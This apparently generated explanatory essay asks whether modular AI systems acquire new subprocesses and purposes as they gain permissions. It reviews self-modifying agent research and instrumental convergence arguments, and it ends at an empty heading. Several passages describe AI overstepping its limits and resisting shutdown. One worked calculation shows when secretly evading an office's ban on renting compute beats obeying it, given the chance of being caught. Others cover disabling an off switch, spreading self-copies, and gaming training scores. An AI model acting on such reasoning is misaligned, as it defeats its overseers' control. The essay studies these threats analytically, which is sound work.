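# Could a general AI built from specialised subsystems acquire new subprocesses and purposes when given more permissions and resources?

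## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A modular AI system consists of specialised parts that each do one kind of work and exchange inputs and outputs with one another. A simple example is a small accounting office's assistant with five parts: a planner that breaks requests into steps, a coder that writes and runs programs, a searcher that looks things up, a memory that stores results, and a scheduler that runs jobs at set times. At first, the office lets the assistant only answer questions. Later, the office also lets it write files, spend money up to a monthly limit and start copies of its own parts, and asks it for the annual accounts by 31 March.

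With the wider permissions, the assistant can do more of what the office wants. It might also create parts that nobody asked for, and those parts, or the assistant as a whole, might come to pursue purposes that nobody assigned. The evidence differs on three separate questions, which are whether new parts would appear, whether new purposes would appear, and whether one would lead to the other.

### Where the modular picture comes from

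The idea that general intelligence is an assembly of narrow parts is much older than language models. Its best-known statement is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In *1 Prologue*, Minsky proposed that one can build a mind from many small parts, "each mindless by itself". His running example, in *1.4 The World of Blocks*, is a child playing with blocks. A part called Builder specialises in making towers, but this is too complicated for any single simple part, so Builder calls on several others. One of them, Add, has to find another block and place it on top. That is also too much for one part, so Add calls on further parts.

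Minsky offered this as a theory of how minds work, including human ones. It makes the modular picture coherent, but it isn't evidence that a machine of this kind would grow. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, came closer to predicting such growth. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent subsystems, which he compared to organs. The heart doesn't catch prey, but an animal can't function without one. He expected a designed AI to begin as a set of primitive subsystems that already fit together. Whatever intelligence the whole system had would then become a tool for building further complexity. He argued for this from general principles, two decades before anyone could try it with language models.

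Many of today's AI agents are built from specialised subsystems. A language model works in a loop, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and may hand parts of the work to sub-agents, which are further runs of a model with their own instructions. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for a version in which the parts are AI services, each performing a bounded task on request.

Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, present their framework as a practical realisation of Minsky's theory. Each module is a small program that runs independently and may call a language model, and the modules coordinate through messages and a shared database of text. The researchers ran about twenty of them on a humanoid robot, ALTER3, at the 2025 architecture biennale in Venice. Over 14 hours, several modules, including the summariser and the task planner, switched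 themselves on and off according to stored memories and reports on the state of the whole system. Another module rewrote the instructions of key modules. The designers had put in all of these modules, so the robot was changing how its existing parts worked rather than adding new ones.

Maruyama and colleagues also suggest that self-awareness may arise from such interactions. Their evidence is mostly text that the robot produced, and the prompts explain much of that text. For instance, a module called Desire had a standing instruction to describe what it would want to do in the scene before the camera, so it was following its prompt when it wrote about wants.

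### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone worried about the office assistant might be making any of three claims. The first two are that it will create new subprocesses, which are running activities that it starts itself, and that it will form new subgoals. The third and most serious is that it will acquire purposes that no longer serve the purpose the office assigned.

Suppose the planner starts six copies of the searcher to look up tax rules, and each copy ends when it returns its answer. The assistant has created six subprocesses. The accounts also require bank statements, so getting them becomes a subgoal, which the assistant drops once the files are in. On 31 March the office has its accounts and nothing is left running. The claims about subprocesses and subgoals are true in this case, but the claim about new purposes is false.

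Computing has long had systems of this sort. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, gave two examples. Unix, an operating system that runs many programs side by side, can acquire a goal whenever a user starts a new process, yet most people would agree that it is not autonomous. It only partly resembles the assistant, because a person starts the process. SOAR, a program architecture intended to be capable of general intelligence, is a closer match because it generates its subgoals automatically at every step of solving a problem. Covrigaru and Lindsay held that even this ability does not make a system autonomous, because each subgoal depends on the goal above it.

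They required an autonomous system to have several independent top-level goals and the ability to choose among them. Those goals need not be new, so a system could be fully autonomous in their sense while pursuing only the goals its designers gave it. Asking whether a system will become autonomous is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether it could acquire new purposes.

A system could also acquire a new purpose without adding subprocesses. The five original parts might never start a copy, and yet, after months of notes had accumulated in the memory, the planner might keep collecting client data whatever the office asked for. Identifying a system's purposes requires looking at what its activity tends towards, because a count of subprocesses measures only how much activity there is.

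### The terms

The table gives the meanings that the terms carry from here on.

| Term | Meaning | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that chooses actions over several steps according to their expected effect on some outcome | The whole assistant, once it can act; perhaps also a single copy of the planner |
| Subsystem | A specialised part that the designers put in | The scheduler |
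| Subprocess | A running activity that the system itself starts, such as a sub-agent, a tool it has written or a scheduled job | An hourly backup job |
| Permission | What a system may do and technically can do | Writing files, spending money |
| Resource | What a system uses up or occupies | Disk space, the monthly budget, the staff's attention |
| Purpose, or goal | An outcome that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards when circumstances change | Finished accounts |
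| Final goal | A goal that a system pursues for itself and not as a means to another | Finished accounts, if the assistant pursues them for no further end |
| Subgoal, or instrumental goal | A goal that a system pursues because it helps to reach another | A safe copy of the working files |
| Lasting purpose | A former subgoal that a system still pursues when the goal behind it is complete, no longer in force, or suffering from the pursuit | Safe copies that the assistant goes on securing after the accounts are done |

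"Agent" is the term most likely to mislead, because writers use it for very different things. Minsky used it for the simplest parts of a mind. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* uses "agency" for an assembly of parts considered by what it can accomplish as a unit. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) observe in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that in computer science, anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them can count as an agent, even an electric door. Philosophers usually call a system an agent only if something can be "up to" it, as it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table.

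Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet it, but the definition in the table is less demanding. In Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its environment, and its adaptive repertoire, which is the range of ways it can interact with that environment. In the office, the assistant's memory is a large part of its history, and its permissions are a large part of its repertoire. If the assistant were an agent by their standard, changing its permissions would alter one of the things its goals depend on, as well as its means of reaching them.

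### When a machine has a goal

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described a way to talk about a program's goals without settling whether it has any or merely runs. His example was a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the electrical events inside the machine, which Dennett called the physical stance, or follow the program's instructions step by step, which he called the design stance. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for either to be practical. That left the intentional stance, which is to ask which move would be most rational given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the computer had about the position. This worked often enough to be useful.

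Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the method into a general rule. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. On Dennett's view, if these predictions are reliable and plentiful, the system has those beliefs and goals, and there is nothing more to having them. A further rule covers subgoals. The observer ascribes to the system a desire for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends.

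The procedure does not depend on whether the machine experiences anything. Dennett said explicitly that players treat a chess computer this way whatever they think about its consciousness, its origin or what it is made of. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes him to the effect that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. So saying that the office assistant has the purpose of finishing the accounts is a claim about prediction. If the bank's website is down, someone who ascribes that purpose will expect the assistant to look for the figures elsewhere, even without knowing anything about the code.

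An obvious objection is that the rule counts too many things as agents. Dennett himself gave the example of a lectern, which might count as a rational agent that stays still because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world. He answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its "desires" to match, so ascribing them gives us no new prediction.

A harder objection to answer is that, on this view, goals exist only for observers too limited to predict behaviour from physics. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from the motion of particles. He argued that they would still miss something real, because countless different movements, by different people, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance would succeed in predicting behaviour is a matter of fact, even if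 an observer chooses not to take it.

Minsky set a stricter condition. In *7.9 Intentions* he allowed that Builder, which rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down, has the persistence that a goal requires, but he also wanted a description of the desired state somewhere inside the system. His model was the difference-engine from *7.8 Difference-Engines*, a machine that contains such a description and whose parts act to reduce differences between the description and the actual situation. Several programs could together keep a disk full, refilling it whenever someone cleared space, without any of them containing a description of a full disk. That collection could have a goal by Dennett's rule but not by Minsky's.

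Dennett's rule is the better starting point for the question about new purposes, since an office with a permanently full disk has the same problem whether or not the system meets Minsky's condition. Minsky's condition is still useful as a further question about mechanism. The two probably differ less in complex systems, because Dennett argued that a machine whose behaviour fits a rich set of goals in many different situations must have an internal organisation that reflects its surroundings.

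### Three tests for a lasting purpose

In February, without being asked, the assistant starts a job that copies the working files to rented storage every hour. The job protects the work on the accounts, since a disk failure in March would mean missing the deadline. It is therefore a new subprocess with a sensible subgoal.

Covrigaru and Lindsay formally define a goal as a pair, G = {s_c, S_f}, where s_c is the system's current state and S_f is a set of final states that does not include s_c. The goal terminates when the system reaches a state in S_f. "Finish the accounts" fits this definition, but the subgoal "Keep a recent copy safe" does not, because the first hour's copying already achieves it and the work is to keep it achieved. Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledge that their definition leaves out goals of this kind. Such a goal has no end point of its own, and it stops only if something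 ties it to the goal it serves.

The completion test checks whether the behaviour continues after the parent goal has been met. In this case, the office meets that goal when it files its accounts on 31 March, so the test is whether the copying continues in April.

The instruction test is whether an activity continues when the instruction changes. Early in March, the office tells the assistant to keep client data on the office's own machines from now on. The test is whether the uploads to rented storage then stop.

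The harm test is whether the assistant keeps pursuing a subgoal when doing so damages the parent goal. By mid-March, the bill for storing backups has used up most of the monthly budget, so the coder cannot buy the tax tables that the accounts need. The test here is whether the assistant cuts back on backups.

A "yes, it continues" is weaker evidence of a purpose than it seems, because an ordinary timer would also go on copying in all three situations, and nobody would credit it with a purpose. The design stance is enough to predict that the timer will run every hour until someone deletes it, and, as with the lectern, ascribing a goal adds nothing to the prediction. We can test for a goal by putting an obstacle in front of the outcome, for instance by closing the storage account. A timer will then produce the same error every hour. If the assistant opens an account with another provider, or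 starts putting copies on the staff's laptops, its behaviour tends towards the outcome by whatever route is open, and ascribing a goal begins to help predict what it will do.

Ignorance is another innocent explanation. Dennett noted that when a prediction about a rational system fails, we first revise our view of what it knows or how it weighs its goals, and only then doubt its rationality. The new instruction may have reached the planner but not the scheduler. The storage bill may have gone to an inbox that no part of the assistant reads. The instruction and harm tests therefore provide little evidence until someone has checked that the part that controls the copying had access to the relevant information.

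The tester may also have the wrong parent goal. If the office once told the assistant to keep client records for six years, and the memory still holds that request, then copying in April serves an assigned purpose that the tester had forgotten. This possibility causes the most trouble for the completion test, because offices rarely write down everything they want. The harm test is less affected, though a standing duty to keep records could still take priority over the accounts. But suppose there is no such duty, and the planner has the storage bill in its working notes. If the assistant then pays for more storage with the money for the tax tables, and finds a new provider when the office closes the account, its backups no longer serve the accounts and have become a lasting purpose.

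## How a modular system makes new subprocesses

Many current AI systems add parts to themselves, as the office assistant did when it started an hourly backup job nobody had asked for. In most cases, their designers meant them to do this. The systems split a task among sub-agents, write tools and store them for later, or rewrite their own code.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a foundation model joined to a scaffold. The foundation model is a large trained network, such as a language model, and the scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Retraining the model gives slower but more stable gains, while changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse. Only the scaffold changed in the self-rewriting experiments described below, so everything those systems added to themselves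 was text or code that a person could read and delete.

### Splitting a task among sub-agents

A system splits a task that is too large for one run of a model or has parts that can run in parallel. The office assistant's planner did this with its six copies of the searcher. Usually only the copies' answers remain, although a copy with permission to write files or add to the shared memory can leave more behind. Unless the designers add another check, only the planner checks the answers, and it receives a report of the work rather than the work itself. If one copy returns last year's tax threshold, the wrong figure may well end up in the accounts.

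*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that uses splitting on a larger scale to improve a coding agent over ten rounds. In each round, a language model proposes seven changes to the agent's code, and seven copies of the agent each carry out one. Each copy works for at most 30 minutes in its own container, a sealed-off environment on the computer. The experiment's software then removes the container and keeps the code change, a description of it and the results of some automatic checks.

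The researchers planned these subprocesses, including how many there would be. They also tried three, five and nine copies. The agent's average score on three coding benchmarks rose from 70.5% with three copies to 76.1% with seven, but nine copies did not improve it further (75.6%).

### Writing tools and keeping them

A sub-agent normally ends with its task, but a tool the system has written can be kept. The system creates, selects, refines and reuses tools in a loop. Suppose the assistant's coder writes a script in January that turns the bank's statements into a table, and saves it with a one-line description. When the February statements arrive, the planner has to find the saved script and choose to use it rather than write a new one. That choice also affects which tools stay in use. Then the bank changes its date format, the script fails, and the coder repairs it. The assistant runs the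 repaired script in March.

The system keeps the code and its description. Often the agent checks the tool only by running it and looking at the result, which catches a script that crashes but may miss one that drops a row without raising an error.

The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. A language model proposed the next task, wrote a program to do it, and revised the program after errors. When the model judged in a separate call that the attempt had succeeded, the system stored the program in a library of skills that later programs could reuse.

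The January script exists because a task would have failed without it. Voyager, by contrast, developed its skills while exploring, and no user supplied a list of tasks that called for them. Its designers had still given it the purpose of exploring, by instructing the model to discover as many different things as possible.

The difference matters when someone later asks what a tool is for. A tool built in response to a failure has a parent goal that one can name, and the reason for keeping the tool ends with that goal. If a tool came from exploration, the reason for keeping it is that it might be useful one day, which never stops being true. The completion test is hard to apply to such a tool because there is no particular task after which it should be retired.

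ELITE falls between these cases. The model looks for weaknesses by reading the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, without a list of failed tasks. In one round, a copy found that the agent's command-line tool did not report whether a command had failed, and added this feature. Another copy changed how the same tool read its output, since the old version timed out on very long results. The system then combined the two changes. In a small trial, the new tool returned all 100,000 lines of output with the correct failure code, which neither copy's version had done alone.

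### Rewriting the system's own code

Programs that change their own methods are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as objects it could alter and test. Its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, which would work without such a user. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change would improve its expected results, but practical systems cannot produce such proofs.

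The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests changes to an agent's code instead of first proving that they will help. It begins with one coding agent and keeps an archive of all the versions that follow. In each round, a fixed step written by the researchers prompts a model to analyse an agent's code and its logs from a benchmark task, then describe one improvement. The agent edits its own code to make that improvement. The system tests the new version on the coding benchmark and adds it to the archive, where it may become the parent of later versions.

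*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised the share of solved tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the smaller set of training tasks, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The method relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at programming. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original system on two tasks outside coding, its median test score was zero on both.

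A hyperagent removes the fixed instruction step. It is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program and can also change itself. At the start, the task agent was one call to a model, and the meta agent had a command line, a file editor and an instruction to "modify any part of the codebase". The meta agent also had access to earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left.

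The researchers ran this system five times for 100 rounds on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. Median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an earlier human-built reviewer. The robotics score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers froze the meta agent in its first form, accuracy was 0 and the robotics score was 0.213.

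The starting score of zero exaggerates the first gain, because the initial program did not give its answers in the required format and part of the improvement was learning to do so. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand to both tasks scored nearly as well, at 59% and 0.348, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The parts the hyperagents added are more informative than the scores. One was a performance tracker that recorded results across versions and calculated whether they were improving. Another was a memory file in which one version left notes for the next, for example that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and version 64 was better balanced. Some hyperagents also wrote code to detect lopsided predictions. In one case, the task agent was accepting 99% of papers and its accuracy was only 49%, which rose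 to 63% after the correction.

As Zhang and colleagues stress, nobody had explicitly requested any of these particular parts, but the instruction did ask for changes of any kind. Logs and notes are standard in software, so a model that has seen a great deal of code could be expected to add them. The result is good evidence that a system with permission to edit itself will create subprocesses its designers did not specify, but weaker evidence that it acquired a new purpose, since each part has an obvious use in raising the score.

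The additions were also useful beyond their original tasks. The researchers gave each evolved meta agent 50 rounds to improve a basic task agent at a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The median gain in test accuracy was 62 percentage points, compared with none for the original meta agent. Here too, the basic task agent initially scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format.

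### Who decides which version continues

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not edit the rule that selects parents for the next round. The researchers had written it by hand. Each version i with score α_i first receives a value

s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α_i − α_mid))),

where α_mid is the average score of the three best versions so far. The rule multiplies this value by 1/(1 + n_i), where n_i is the number of working children that the version already has. The probability of selection is proportional to the product.

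A version that scores α_mid and has three working children gets 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. One that scores 0.2 lower and has no children gets about 0.119, so the two have nearly the same chance. The rule favours higher-scoring versions but still gives those with few working children a chance to be chosen. This mattered because many of the lines that led to the best versions passed through weaker ones.

A hyperagent can change how it works and how it improves, but under the closed rule it tends to have descendants only if it does well on tasks that the researchers chose. Over many rounds, the line of versions therefore tends towards high scores on those tasks. The tracker and the memory file served that purpose, so they count as subgoals. If the researchers replaced the paper-review task with another, selection would start to favour different versions in the next round, whatever the current ones contained.

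This control is loose because the rule uses only each version's score and number of children. A version that made needless copies of its notes would be as likely to be selected as one that didn't, if both had the same score and number of children. Zhang and colleagues also warn that versions may find ways to raise the score without doing the intended task any better. They gave the agents no access to the final test tasks, but acknowledge that agents could still game the training score.

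A hyperagent could also get around the closed rule. Some hyperagents adapted to the number of rounds left, making ambitious changes early and cautious ones late. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system with this ability could run its own small evolutionary search within a single round. The rule for picking winners in that search would be ordinary code inside the hyperagent, so it could edit that rule.

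In a preliminary test, the researchers opened the outer rule as well. The system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest version in the archive could rewrite the method. In all five runs it soon replaced random choice with variants of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for options that have had few tries:

priority = normalised score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)).

Here n is the number of children a version has, N is the total number of children, and c sets the weight of the bonus. In several runs, the system later added code that increased exploration when progress stalled.

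With the editable rule, the system in effect rediscovered textbook search methods. Its average score over both tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the handwritten textbook rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The formulas matter more than the scores for the question of new purposes. The example formulas that Zhang and colleagues print add bonuses for variety and for recent versions, but they still build on the benchmark score, and the system could not change the evaluation that produces that score. It gained control over how to search, but not over what counted as success. The test therefore gives no evidence about a system that could rewrite its own evaluation.

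### Improvement without a score

In ELITE, the system that runs seven copies at a time, no version attempts a benchmark task until all ten rounds are over, so scores play no part in the rounds themselves. After the seven copies have made their changes, a model reads the results, decides which mechanisms fit together, and builds one new version from them. Fixed automatic checks then test whether this version loads, runs and calls its tools in the right order. If it fails, ELITE keeps the old version.

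On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to change real software projects, ELITE's average score over three runs rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Ren and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent and got 86.7%, but that system had used results on the same tasks to guide its choices. On two sets of 50 tasks that had guided neither system, ELITE improved from 64.0% to 73.3% and from 64.0% to 69.3%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores fell slightly. Ten percentage points on 50 tasks is five tasks, so the size of ELITE's advantage is uncertain. Its gains were also smaller with a second language model, with the SWE-bench Pro score rising from 33.3% to 45.6%.

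ELITE states its own capability objectives when prompted to. The researchers prompt the system for seven proposals to improve a coding agent, and each proposal must include the current limitation, the proposed mechanism and a capability objective. The system chooses the objective, but only as a means to an end already set in the prompt, so in this report's terms it is generating subgoals rather than choosing its purposes.

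Without a score, those subgoals are less closely tied to the assigned purpose. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, five new versions passed the checks and measured performance rose overall from 60.0% to 86.7%, but two of the five were worse than the version they replaced. The loop could not detect this because the researchers measured performance only afterwards. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have recorded the drop and become less likely to build on those versions.

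The table sets out what each system could change.

| System | Open to editing | Closed to editing | What decides which version continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The step that writes improvement instructions, the model, the benchmark, the selection rule | Mainly benchmark scores |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow, the number and arrangement of model calls, and the meta agent itself | The evaluation, the task data, the model, the number of rounds, the selection rule | Scores and the number of working children |
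| Hyperagents, preliminary test | The same parts and the selection rule | The evaluation, the task data, the model, the number of rounds | A rule that the newest version can rewrite |
| ELITE | The agent's prompts, tools, utilities and control logic | The model, the tests, the evaluation code, the improvement procedure and its checks | A model's reading of the code, followed by fixed checks |

Some of ELITE's changes added subprocesses that run on every later task. In one round, a copy added a final step in which the agent reviews its own work. On a recorded task, this step removed three leftover database files containing 15,710 lines of text that did not belong in the answer. Other changes reduced the agent's activity. In a different run, the system replaced a call to the language model with a simple scan of the files that did the same job. The researchers had encouraged this by instructing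 the model not to add repeated passes of the whole agent.

### Pools of tools that many agents share

A population of agents can also share a store of tools. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) proposes such populations as a subject for artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. In its definition, each agent has a lasting memory, can act without a prompt, and has access to a common pool of tools and skills. Agents write tools and add them to the pool, and other agents use them and combine them into new ones. The population's abilities would then grow without the designers fixing them in advance.

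Najarro and colleagues propose that such a pool "may arise" when agents can act on their own and share tools. They recommend the set-up for studying open-ended growth because researchers could see a new skill as it spreads. To demonstrate growth, someone would have to count how many tools were used by agents other than the one that wrote them, and how many later tools built on those. A large pool alone would prove little, since scripts that no agent runs again add nothing to what the agents can do.

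The self-rewriting experiments partly measure inheritance. In the ELITE run that the researchers analysed by hand, 25 of 41 eligible proposals had their main mechanism carried over into a combined version. Hyperagents can consult the whole archive of earlier versions, and Zhang and colleagues found that new features often drew on older ones. However, both systems had one assigned aim and ran within a closed procedure, which would not be true of a free population.

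That difference could matter a good deal for the system's purposes. Najarro and colleagues suggest that in a population of this kind, markets, users or other agents could supply the selection pressure instead of a score set beforehand. Tools would then spread because other agents adopt them, whether or not they serve what any owner wanted. Perhaps nobody in an open pool would decide what counts as success, a choice the researchers made in the main Hyperagents experiments.

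### What goes wrong

A system that keeps adding parts can easily make the same part twice. If the January script has a poor description, the planner may not find it in February, and the coder will write another. If the two scripts round amounts differently, the accounts will depend on which one runs. Ren and colleagues expected duplicates, because they instruct the model to avoid near-identical proposals, and their step for combining changes includes a required check for mechanisms that overlap or conflict. The office assistant has no such check unless somebody builds one.

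Routing, which means getting each request to the right tool in a form the tool accepts, also breaks easily. One of ELITE's copies wrote new code to recognise tool requests in more formats, but the code could fail when a command contained a curly bracket, and the request then never reached the tool. Of five test formats, the original agent handled one, the copy's version handled two, and the combined version handled all five. Automatic checks kept two other combined versions out of use because they called tools in the wrong order or exceeded the limit on calls.

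When Ren and colleagues removed those checks, ten rounds of changes lowered the agent's average score over the three benchmarks from 62.7% to 52.0%. With the checks in place, the average was 76.1%.

But a tool can pass these basic checks and still do the wrong thing. One copy wrote an editing function that used the closest match when it could not find the exact text. When asked to replace the variable timeout_s in a file that did not contain it, the function changed a different variable, timeout_ms, without raising an error. The combining step changed the function to ignore only trailing spaces, and it then rejected the faulty request.

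## Why more permissions and resources produce new subgoals

Hyperagents wrote themselves memory files and performance trackers that helped with two unrelated jobs, judging papers and training a simulated robot. According to an argument older than today's language-model agents, systems with very different final goals will tend to form the same few subgoals, including getting resources, staying in operation and improving themselves, because these are useful for many goals. If so, we can predict part of what the office assistant will do with wider permissions before we know its tasks.

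### Drives and shared means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) derived these drives for a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm improves every later game. It has a reason to protect its goal, because a change that accidentally altered the goal would spoil those games. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

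The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner pull. Most people have good reason to file a tax return whatever their other goals, but nobody would call that a drive. Similarly, the office assistant could have a reason to get more disk space without having a drive to get it.

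Bostrom discussed five such subgoals, along with circumstances in which an agent would do better without them.

| Subgoal | Why it helps with many goals | When it may not be worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A system that is still running can act for its goal later | An exact copy can do the same work |
| Keeping final goals unchanged | A later version with the same goal will go on working for it | Others will make a deal only with a system that adopts a different goal |
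| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions | Reliable advice is already at hand |
| Better technology | More output from the same input | Learning and fitting in the new tool costs more than it saves |
| More resources | Computing time, energy and matter serve almost any project | Acquisition is expensive, or competitors already hold the resources |

The second row applies only to final goals. Bostrom expected an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. A planner that reasons this way would drop the hourly backups once the office has filed its accounts and the copies have no further use. So the argument gives a reason to expect new subgoals, but no reason to expect them to last after they stop being useful.

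Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known example in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. It does not need a survival instinct to have this incentive. If it has no other task, it loses this reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

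### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to the coffee robot only if the robot can plan. Omohundro required a system to have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) likewise limits its argument to systems that plan and understand what gaining power would let them do. A timer that copies files every hour has no such model, so the argument does not apply to it.

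The goal must also extend far enough into the future for preparation to be useful. Bostrom derived self-preservation as a subgoal for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Most preparation for a two-second task would take longer than the task itself.

Finally, the system must be able to take the useful action without using too many resources. A chess program that can only choose moves will never buy a faster processor, however well it plays. Omohundro's robot could buy one because he assumed it could act on the world beyond the board.

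### The decision in numbers

Suppose the office assistant's planner scores outcomes by its assigned goal, giving 100 for completing the annual accounts correctly and 0 for failing. With its present equipment, the assistant succeeds with probability 0.60, so the expected value is 60. If it rents extra computing time, the coder can run every calculation twice, which raises the probability of success to 0.75 and the expected value to 75, a gain of 15.

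The planner rents computing time at a cost of 5, which leaves it 10 better off, but not at a cost of 20, which would leave it 5 worse off. Getting more computing time is therefore a subgoal only at the lower cost, although the final goal is the same in both cases.

Now suppose that the planner can make a single payment of 40 for computing time that it keeps, and that similar tasks keep arriving. After two tasks the purchase has brought in 30, which is less than it cost. After three it has brought in 45, so acquisition pays from the third task. In general, the planner acquires the resource if

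n × V × (p₁ − p₀) > c,

where n is the number of tasks, V is the value of each, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of success without and with the resource, and c is the total cost.

Without permission, the assistant has no means of renting computing time, so the comparison of 15 with 5 changes nothing. But getting permission can itself become a subgoal. Suppose asking the office causes a delay that lowers the plan's value by 2, and the office agrees half the time. The expected gain from asking is 0.5 × (15 − 5) − 2 = 3, so the planner asks.

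If the office forbids renting but leaves the assistant with the payment details, the assistant could still rent. Omohundro expected an intelligent machine to treat barriers to its goals as problems to solve. Whether getting around this rule is worthwhile depends on what happens if the office finds out. Suppose the office would then shut the assistant down before it finished the accounts. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the workaround is worth 0.80 × 75 − 5 = 55, which is less than the 60 the planner has without it. If the chance is 5%, the workaround is worth 66.25. It is worth more than following the rule whenever the chance is below about 13%. These figures include no penalty for breaking the rule itself, and a planner that gave weight to the office's wishes would need to add one.

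What an agent gives up by using resources matters most when it is close to nothing, because even a tiny gain then justifies using them. Bostrom's example was an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again. Suppose the planner is 99% sure that it filed the accounts correctly, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first three checks raise its confidence by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points. If it gives up nothing by checking, it never has a reason to stop, but if each check uses resources it values at 0.05 points, it stops after two. The endless checking would look like a failure of the completion test, though by the planner's own estimate the parent goal is never quite complete.

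A longer lifetime raises n, the number of times the gain recurs, but only if the planner counts later tasks. If it values each task half as much as the one before, the gains are 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on. Their total never exceeds 30, so the payment of 40 is never worthwhile, even if the assistant runs forever.

The same arithmetic applies to new subprocesses. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, describes how a system can protect itself by making copies of itself, or proxy agents that promote its goals, and spreading them across different places. Suppose the assistant's machine has a 10% chance of breaking down before the deadline, which lowers the original expected value from 60 to 54. A second copy on another machine, which fails independently, raises it to 59.4, a gain of 5.4. A third copy adds only 0.54. If each extra copy uses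 resources worth 1, the planner starts only one extra copy.

This also limits how much the planner would give up for any resource. If a single task has a 60% chance of success, even a resource that guaranteed success would add only 40 percentage points. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about the strength of such desires. A nation state may seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may also care somewhat about the people in other states. The growth that worried Omohundro and Bostrom requires a goal with much more to gain, or resources the planner can get by giving up almost nothing.

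### When the system is unsure of its goal

The coffee robot's incentive changes if it does not know exactly what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or show the plan to a human, who may switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how good the plan is.

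Suppose the assistant plans to cancel an insurance policy the office may no longer need. Its planner estimates a 0.6 probability that cancelling would gain the office 10 and a 0.4 probability that it would lose the office 10. Cancelling at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting for a manager who stops the plan only when it is bad has an expected value of 6, because the manager prevents the loss. The assistant therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the off switch alone and waits than if it cancels at once.

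This advantage disappears when the planner is certain that cancelling is worth 10, since a perfect manager would always let it proceed. If the manager wrongly stops one good plan in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting without permission is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Their answer to Russell's problem therefore depends on the machine being uncertain and the human being a fairly good judge.

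### What Turner and colleagues proved

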